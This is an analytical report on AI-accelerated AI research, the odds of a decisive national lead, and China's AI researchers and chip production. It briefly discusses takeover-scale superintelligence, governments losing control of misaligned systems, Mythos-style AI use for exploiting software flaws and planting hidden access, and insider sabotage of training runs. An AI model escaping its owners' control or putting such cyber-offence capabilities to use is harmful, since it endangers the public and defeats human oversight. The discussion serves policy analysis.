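Recursive self-improvement ranges from software that helps programmers to models that build their successors without people. *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's December 2026 study of American technology controls, concludes that the full version is not yet possible but may be near. The leading companies already use partial versions but disagree about how much they matter.

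Anthropic reports the largest effects. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code's quality had held up, the increase would still imply that researchers' output had more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

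Anthropic has also begun to publish how much of its research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. However, a model can lead a lot of work without making the whole process much faster.

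METR studied the speed of the whole process. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

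The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI handles best. But METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further in the next year, and it had to leave out the evidence it found most persuasive.

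In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much METR's result implies researchers have sped up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's ability depends on the quality of its methods multiplied by its training compute. For ability to improve twice as fast without extra compute, methods have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Better methods come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times. Researchers also use up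 the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

These figures support both sides. AI already seems to make Anthropic's researchers far more productive, but ten times the labour has only doubled the pace, which suggests that limits on experiments and ideas hold back most of the gain. Cotra gives more weight to the first point. She writes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

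Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. As AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute brings AI's share below half. The acceleration is just as large, but a country short of chips would find it harder to copy. Anthropic's experience also doesn't test what AI can do with a fixed stock of chips.

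At first, Google's account was quite different. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of the work. Decrypt reported that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International. Google's research may have sped up during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help with parts of the work that the October assessment did not consider significant overall. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a systematic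 assessment, while Kavukcuoglu's remark came without figures.

Google's results also suggest that self-improvement is not yet giving the leading companies a compounding advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's model 53 points on an index of AI ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points more than Google's previous large model. Google reported no speed-up from self-improvement, so it should have fallen further behind if rivals had such an advantage, but it drew level in one release. However, Google has far more compute than any Chinese company, so this is better evidence about competition within the United States than about China's chances.

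As of 2026, there is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence that the speed-up feeds on itself. A single rise in the pace could mean that p is above 1, or just that k rose once and exponential growth resumed at a higher rate. If doubling times kept getting shorter while compute grew no faster than before, that would be much better evidence that p is above 1.

### How likely is a runaway lead?

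Forecasters who have seen much the same evidence still give very different odds of a software-only singularity. In November 2026, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil put the chance of one within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, had still shortened his timeline considerably. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and a colleague had put AGI about three decades away, but by November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040.

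Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, goes further than Erdil. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as giving a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Patel now expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from failing at high school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He argues that AI research suits these systems even better, because a company only needs to know whether a new method works, not why.

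Patel's comparison is persuasive about finding ideas but weaker about testing them. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, but a new training method that looks good in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out requires an experiment that uses a lot of compute. Compute therefore matters more in AI research than it did in the mathematical breakthroughs.

None of these forecasts gives the probability that one country would gain a decisive advantage. Self-improvement could arrive in several places within months. The models also might not do what their owners want, and a government that lost control of its system would gain nothing from its lead. Arbel and Tokson think it would be reckless to deploy a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it reliably with human goals.

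### What did the Mythos lead give in practice?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected cyber defenders in April 2026, is the closest a frontier model has come so far to a military breakthrough. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence was less clear on whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

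The model found flaws faster than the defenders could use the lead to fix them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical count of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The count showed 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Someone has to check each report, write a repair and persuade users to install it, so faster discovery mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

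An attacker would have had fewer such delays, since one successful break-in can be enough. With a model like Mythos, a government could have stolen files or planted hidden access in power grids and telephone networks, and that access might have lasted well after its rivals had similar models. But using the access would also reveal it to defenders, who could then study the method, repair the flaw and disconnect machines. On 9 June, only two months after the restricted release, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

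The Mythos lead was therefore real and potentially dangerous, but short. It gave the United States a chance to repair its systems first and would have been valuable for espionage. Nothing in the public record suggests the United States could have used it to disarm another country.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy its attacker's cities even after losing nearly everything else, so a decisive military advantage would require a way to neutralise those weapons. China has hundreds of warheads, on road-mobile launchers, in silos and on submarines. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could defeat such forces. Like the United States and Russia, China keeps many of its nuclear systems off computer networks, which makes them harder to hack.

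An attacker would also need to succeed almost every time. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, that rises to 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of a nuclear strike in return. A single flaw in the system that sends launch orders would be more dangerous because it could disable many weapons at once, so governments keep older, separate systems as backups.

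AI could still weaken deterrence. It could search satellite images for mobile launchers, detect the faint sound of a submarine in sensor data or help design better missile defences. Most of these uses also need equipment. A navy can't hear a submarine where it has no sensors, and building thousands of interceptors would take years and be visible to the rival. To be decisive, a lead in software would need to last that long, or AI would have to speed up factories as much as it speeds up research. China's manufacturing strength would then be an advantage.

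Arbel and Tokson admit that a system far more capable than any human might find methods that nobody can foresee or counter. This is the best remaining argument for a decisive advantage, and evidence about today's weapons can't refute it. But a government that relied on such a method would be staking its survival on something untested working perfectly the first time. A government might also not use its advantage. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet programme.

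### Would a rival sit and wait?

A rival can prevent a decisive advantage without catching up if it can stop the leader from gaining one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) base their *Superintelligence Strategy* on the expectation that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

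Hendrycks and his co-authors think a rival would begin by spying on AI projects and then secretly damage them, for example by having an insider spoil a training run. If that failed, it could attack data centres or their power supplies, first with open cyberattacks and finally with missiles. They think something like this standoff already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on what would provoke each response, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify what happens inside them.

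Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described a harsher option, in which the United States would halt its own development above certain thresholds and use all its power to prevent foreign programmes or, if necessary, destroy them. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on each side's fear of sabotage to restrain both, while this option would have one country enforce the limit on everyone else.

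One difficulty with deterrence by sabotage is knowing when to act. Unlike a missile launch, which satellites can see, self-improvement increases gradually inside a company. Even with 11 weeks of access to Anthropic, METR could not say whether the pace of progress had risen by a tenth or nearly tripled. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Foreign spies are unlikely to assess this better than evaluators the company invited in.

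Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Companies keep copies of their models and spread their work over many sites. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. A delay of a few months could let a close rival catch up, but one much further behind would have to attack repeatedly.

Finally, the threat has to be believable. China might well risk a secret cyberattack on an American laboratory, but a missile strike on a data centre in Texas would mean war between nuclear powers. Leaders would order one only if they thought waiting was worse. Arbel and Tokson warn that leaders might think so, and might even use nuclear weapons first, if they believed a rival was about to make their nuclear arsenal useless. Leaders could attack even if they were wrong about how close the rival was.

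## How much does a country's supply of researchers count?

A country that has fallen behind in AI can catch up by getting more compute or by having its researchers find better methods. Jensen Huang told Patel that China has "50% of the world's AI researchers" and called them its fundamental advantage. If he is right, American chip controls do not reduce China's greatest strength. His figure is about right by one way of counting researchers and too high by several others. How much the number matters depends on what researchers can achieve when they are short of chips.

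### Does China have half of the world's AI researchers?

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so most comparisons between countries are based on researchers who publish at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective annual conferences. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the best-known series. The think tank, part of the Paulson Institute, randomly sampled 175 papers with 675 authors from the 2019 conference and 186 papers with 867 authors from 2022. It used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to find where each author took a first degree, went to graduate school and worked. The margin of error is 7%.

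Huang's figure best matches counts based on where researchers took their first degree, which is a rough guide to where they come from. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put China's share at 29% in 2019 and 47% in 2022. The Economist later found that half of the researchers presenting at the 2025 conference had begun their careers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The growth between 2019 and 2022 is far too large to be a sampling error, but the small rise since then could be one.

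Many of these researchers work outside China. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report that 56% of the 2019 authors with a Chinese first degree were at American institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. According to City AM, nearly 70% of China's graduates were staying in China by 2025, and the country's share of the workforce had risen accordingly.

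| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | – |
| Working or studying in China | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
| Working or studying in the US | 59% | 42% | – |

The 2025 figures may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones. City AM says the proportion of graduates who stay in China has more than doubled since 2019, but if the 2019 figure was 37%, it has not quite doubled. Still, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, also found that China's contribution had grown rapidly and become the largest of any country. They analysed every accepted paper from 2024 and 2025 instead of a sample.

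The United States' share of authors fell even though their number did not, because the conference was growing quickly. It accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and, according to KrASIA, 5,290 in 2025. Scaling MacroPolo's samples up to the whole conference suggests that the number of authors at American institutions rose by about 60% between 2019 and 2022, while the number at Chinese institutions rose more than fivefold.

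China's share is lower among the most successful researchers. In 2022, NeurIPS chose about 2% of submitted papers for oral presentation, and MacroPolo looked up all 955 of their authors. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that just over a quarter of them came from China and that far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country.

Wider counts of researchers favour China. MacroPolo notes that studies based on citations tend to give China a much larger share, especially when they cover more than 100,000 papers and set a low bar for citations. City AM cites a count by the research company Digital Science in which China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produced more graduates and PhDs in fields relevant to AI, while the United States had a larger share of the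 top researchers. The top group may change as China's researchers gain experience, since nearly half of them are still students, compared with around 30% in the West.

Huang's claim that most of the researchers in the AI laboratories are Chinese also overstates their share at American institutions as a whole. In 2022, people of Chinese origin made up 38% of top researchers at those institutions and people of American origin 37%, according to figures reported by zhangxinyue (2025). The researchers of Chinese origin strengthen American AI for as long as they stay, so counting them as China's is misleading. China's share of top researchers by place of work is closer to three-eighths than to half.

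### Who built DeepSeek's models?

Conference papers are a poor guide to who works on frontier models. Companies keep much of their best research secret, and many NeurIPS authors work on other problems. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) points out that affiliations can also mislead, because many leading authors hold posts at both a university and an AI company.

DeepSeek is unusual in publishing long lists of the people behind its models. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers and established past employers or universities for 201 of them. Of these 201, 111 (55%) had only had Chinese affiliations, and 49 (24%) had spent time at an American institution, most for one year.

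The two researchers' update for the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had American ties, and this group was cited most often. Foreign experience was more common in the company's core group, the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. Only ten of them had never had a foreign affiliation.

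These numbers are approximate. Not everyone on the lists is a researcher. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model credits 148 people in research and engineering, but also 30 who labelled data and 17 in business and compliance. Zegart and Johnston took career histories from OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, which would miss someone who studied abroad without publishing anything. Some OpenAlex records also seem to combine different people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a fuel cell manufacturer, which are unlikely places to find many language model engineers. Such mistakes would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are.

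Even so, the studies are good evidence that a Chinese company can build a strong model mainly with people who trained at home. They are weaker evidence for another of the Hoover Institution's conclusions, that America trains researchers who then leave. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on Chinese models, so their sample excluded most researchers who stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang started with Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 out of 100 were still in the United States six years later.

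DeepSeek's staff were also more experienced than many people assumed. Their median number of citations was 249 in 2025, compared with 338 for the team behind OpenAI's o1. The OpenAI team's mean was about four times as high as DeepSeek's because it had more highly cited researchers. DeepSeek's median has since risen to 681, but partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's papers.

The size of these teams matters for Huang's argument because both countries have many times more top researchers than any one model needs. Zegart and Johnston counted 265 authors for o1, and DeepSeek named only 18 core contributors to R1. A larger population gives companies a better choice of people and more chances that somebody has an important idea. But China already has enough researchers for several frontier laboratories, and an extra thousand would probably help them less than you might expect from the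 raw totals.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Huang argued to Patel that computer science offers much larger gains than hardware. He said Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, now adds about 25% a year, while better algorithms can improve performance tenfold. He also said Chinese researchers have invented extremely smart algorithms because they are short of compute.

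The 25% figure leaves out the growth in the number of chips. Earlier in the same interview, Patel said that Nvidia was more than tripling the total computing power it supplied each year. Algorithms have improved at a broadly similar pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. That is a large gain, but it doesn't establish that most of AI's progress came from algorithms.

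DeepSeek's V2 model is a good example of what Huang had in mind. It combined a mixture of experts with a new way of keeping track of the text the model has already read. In the summary reprinted by Zegart and Johnston, DeepSeek reported gains that few chip upgrades achieve at once: V2 cost 42.5% less to train than its predecessor, needed 93.3% less memory to keep track of text, and could produce text up to 5.76 times as fast.

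DeepSeek also published the method, so American companies could use it. If a method doubles what every chip can do, a country with seven times as many chips still has seven times as much effective compute. A better algorithm narrows the gap only while the rival doesn't have it, or if it works better on the weaker country's chips.

Anthropic objects that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require compute. It describes better algorithms as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Patel made much the same reply to Huang, arguing that extra compute is so valuable to China's researchers because they are skilled.

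DeepSeek's spending supports this objection. The company said V3 cost about $6 million to train, but that covered only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. If those experts are roughly right, the final run used only a small part of the compute DeepSeek needed to develop its models.

Still, good researchers can save compute. They can choose the most promising ideas and test them on small models first. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, a company can run a thousand tests for the price of one. Economists measure how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. With compute K and researchers L given equal weight, research effort F is:

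F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Compute and researchers are substitutes when σ is above 1, so enough researchers can make up for missing compute, and complements when σ is below 1, so the scarcer one limits how much the other contributes. The formula becomes the square root of K × L when σ is 1, and the smaller of K and L when σ is 0.

Suppose a country has a quarter of the leader's compute:

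| How compute and researchers combine | Research effort with as many researchers as the leader | With twice as many | Researchers needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 58% | 96% | 2.1 times as many |
| In between (σ = 1) | 50% | 71% | 4 times as many |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 40% | 44% | No number is enough |
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 25% | 25% | No number is enough |

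Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress is a version of the middle case that weights labour slightly more than compute. By that formula, the country would need about three times as many researchers to keep up.

### Which case is closer to the truth?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought per employee between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages during those years, so if compute could easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought much more of it per employee. When wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises about sixfold if σ is 2.58 and doesn't rise at all if σ is 0. The companies did buy far more compute per employee, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58.

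They got the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of raw computation. As models grew, each experiment at close to full size took more compute, so its price rose faster than wages even though computation itself got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they could not do without the experiments. This time the estimate was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements.

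Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of their wage data came from sources such as job advertisements. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments each company could run never changes, yet the second estimate depends on it. The first estimate also has a problem, because if raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result.

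Whitfill and Wu, writing later with Cunningham and colleagues (2026), still leave the question open. They add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on companies continuing to scale up compute. This makes Huang's account less convincing, because the fast progress he attributes to researchers happened while their compute was also growing fast.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what China's researchers could achieve. By Colin Kahl's figures, American companies control about seven times as much compute as Chinese companies. Suppose the two countries had equal numbers of researchers and devoted the same share of their compute to research. At σ = 2.58, China's research effort would be about half of America's, so its researchers would make up for much of the compute gap. If researchers and compute were perfect complements, China's effort would be a seventh of America's, and its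 researchers would make up for none of the gap.

Even at σ = 2.58, China would need about 2.4 times as many researchers as the United States to close the gap completely. If China has 37% of the top researchers, the American share would have to be below 16%, but it was 42% in 2022. China may have enough researchers by Digital Science's much broader count, but many of them probably can't do frontier research. The formula's equal weights are also a guess, and giving researchers more weight would help China. On present evidence, Huang is right that a large research force is a major advantage, but he is probably wrong that it makes a chip shortage unimportant.

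### What changes if AI does more of the research?

If AI can do a researcher's job, a country's supply of researchers depends partly on its supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu write the total as:

L = H + A × K / c

A country's research labour is its human researchers plus the AI researchers it can run. The number of AI researchers depends on how much compute is available for them, how efficiently the software uses it, and how much compute each one needs. Suppose two countries have 5,000 human researchers each, but one has seven times as much compute and can run 70,000 AI researchers while the other can run 10,000. Their totals are 75,000 and 15,000, so the first country has five times as much research labour with the same number of human researchers.

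As the number of AI models doing research grows, the ratio of research labour between the two countries approaches seven to one. The weaker country then has a seventh of the leader's labour and a seventh of its compute for experiments, so its research effort is a seventh of the leader's whatever the value of σ. Skilled people would no longer offset its shortage of chips. The gap could be wider if the leader's models were also better researchers.

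Human researchers could become more valuable before they become less so. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement one another, only some of which AI can do at first. Once AI can do its share quickly, progress depends on how quickly people can do the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI that lacks taste, meaning good judgement about what to try. A country with many experienced researchers would have an advantage at that stage, but this would shrink as models learned to do the remaining tasks.

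Human researchers still matter to AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that, since coding agents appeared, each one-point gain on an index of AI ability has made AI research about 9% more productive. That figure would have to be at least 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. But it has been growing, and if that continues, China's large research force will be most valuable in the next few years and less valuable after that, unless China also gets many more chips.

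## How many advanced AI chips can China make?

China's researchers can make up for only part of its shortage of compute, so a lot depends on how many AI chips it can make itself. China will have AI chips, but public estimates suggest it won't have nearly enough. Huang told Patel that China makes 60% or more of the world's "mainstream chips", and called the idea that it won't have AI chips "completely nonsense". But Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will probably produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly with foreign memory.

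### Why doesn't a large chip industry guarantee AI chips?

Huang gave no source for the 60%, and even an exact figure wouldn't show how many advanced AI chips China can make. Mainstream chips control products such as cars, washing machines and phone chargers. Manufacturers make them on older process nodes, where the patterns are coarse and old machines are good enough. An AI chip needs tens of billions of closely packed transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. To make AI chips, a factory that makes chips for washing machines would need finer lithography machines, better equipment for many other steps, and engineers who know how to keep defects rare.

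SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, can make AI chips, but not as well as TSMC. It lacks EUV, so it prints its finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce errors. Epoch AI, which modelled Huawei's production in 2026, reports that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

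Huang also overstated how good 7nm chips are when he called them "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the last chip Nvidia made at 7nm was the A100, from 2020. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, which admires Huang in other ways, judged that he stretched the truth most when he talked about Chinese factories.

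### How do wafers become AI chips?

A factory prints many copies of a processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and cuts it into pieces called dies. It then packages the working dies with memory. If memory is plentiful, the number of finished chips a year is:

chips = W × n × y × s / d

W is the number of wafers a year, n is the number of dies on each wafer, y is the share of dies that work, s is the share of chips that survive packaging, and d is the number of dies in each chip.

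Estimates of W vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that China's output was below 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The estimates may differ partly because SemiAnalysis counted what the factories could process, while Nikkei counted what they produced. Huawei also has to share SMIC's wafers with other customers, including Cambricon, which Tom's Hardware says is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

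The share of dies that work depends heavily on their size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share is:

y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

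That probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in its new chip, the Ascend 950. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the previous chip, the 910C, has two of about 665. McGuire noticed that the new chip is less powerful on paper than the old one and suspected that SMIC was struggling. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones, so Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

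The following calculation for the Ascend 950 is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes Huawei gets 20,000 wafers a month, which SemiAnalysis considers enough for millions of Ascend dies. The packaging figure is a CSIS estimate for the 910C, reported in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 240,000 | Assumed: 20,000 a month |
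| Dies on those wafers | 34.3 million | About 143 fit on each wafer |
| Dies that work | 12.1 million | Assumed: 35% |
| Finished chips, with plentiful memory | 4.5 million | Two dies per chip; assumed 75% survive packaging |
| Compute of those chips | 2.3 million H100s' worth | Each equals about half an H100 |
| Chips that Huawei's Chinese-made HBM could supply in 2026 | 240,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
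| Compute of those chips | 120,000 H100s' worth | Each equals about half an H100 |

On these assumptions, SMIC could make enough processors for about 19 times as many chips as Chinese HBM could supply. With the same number of wafers, memory would still be scarcer than processors unless fewer than 2% of the processor dies worked.

### Why is memory the tightest limit?

HBM is hard to make because thousands of tiny vertical wires have to connect the layers of each stack, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, but Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip, so most of the increase will come too late for chips finished in 2026. Chinese HBM is also about two generations behind the best.

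Huawei has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American export controls on HBM took effect, and smugglers have brought in more since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei's chip designs suggest that Huang was wrong when he told Patel that China has "plenty of HBM2 memory". Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950, and one of them, the 950PR, seems to use a slower and cheaper kind of memory instead of HBM. Epoch AI inferred this from the chip's specifications and a photograph, so it isn't certain. But the 950PR can fetch only 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the older 910C, and Huawei would have little reason to accept that if it had plenty of HBM.

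The slower version is still useful for processing a user's question. At that stage, the model does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so slow memory matters less. Slow memory does slow the model down when it writes the answer, because it has to fetch its numbers again for every word. Huawei can therefore use the 950PR to process questions and save its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's chips this year.

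### How much does Huawei produce?

When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang answered "millions". The Decoder reports much lower estimates from SemiAnalysis, of about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

Even those figures overstate what China could make by itself. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei, in breach of American export controls, after a Chinese proxy company placed the order. Those dies may have been enough for nearly all the Ascend chips of both years. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Those stocks are running out, so 2026 is the first real test of how many AI chips China can make in its own factories.

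Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match the high case in McGuire's analysis. McGuire's middle case uses the highest public estimates of Huawei's output, and the high case doubles them. Anthropic doesn't mention that the figures match a high case, though this would help its argument, since the middle case gives Huawei an even smaller share.

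| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2026 | Nvidia chips, 2026 | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3%, then 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4%, then 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Just under 4%, at most 6% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 5.9 million | About 0.5% |

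McGuire forecasts that Huawei's share will fall even though it will double its output, because Nvidia will make 50% more chips each year and each generation will be much more powerful than the last.

Epoch AI reached almost the same share for 2026 by estimating how many chips each supply of memory would allow, rather than assuming a total. It counted 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 more with smuggled HBM. It expects fewer Huawei chips than McGuire's high case but also fewer from Nvidia, so the share hardly changes. Without the foreign memory, Huawei's share would be about 2%. The smuggling figures are largely guesswork, based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

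Some reports count dies instead of chips, which makes Huawei's output look larger. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei would make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for about 800,000 two-die chips.

The forecast for 2027 may now be too low. McGuire assumed Huawei would still be making the Ascend 950 that year, because the more powerful 960 was not due until the end of the year. In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch one version of the 960, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, so if all 4 million chips in McGuire's high case were 960s, Huawei's share would be about 4% instead of 2%. But Huawei also admitted that its supply can't keep up, according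 to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), and launching a chip earlier doesn't give Huawei more memory.

These percentages compare what two companies make in a year, not how much compute the two countries have. They leave out chips from Cambricon and other Chinese designers, as well as Google's and Amazon's. Kahl's figures show a smaller gap, with American companies having about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, because they count the compute each side controls, wherever the chips came from. Imports can make a big difference to China's total. The 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November can do about two-thirds as much arithmetic as all the chips Huawei is expected to make this year.

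Huang's narrower claim, that China already has enough chips to train a dangerous model, could still be right. A single training run needs far fewer chips than Nvidia produces in a year, and China could concentrate its best chips on one run. It would then have fewer left for experiments and for running the finished model.

### When could China make its own lithography machines?

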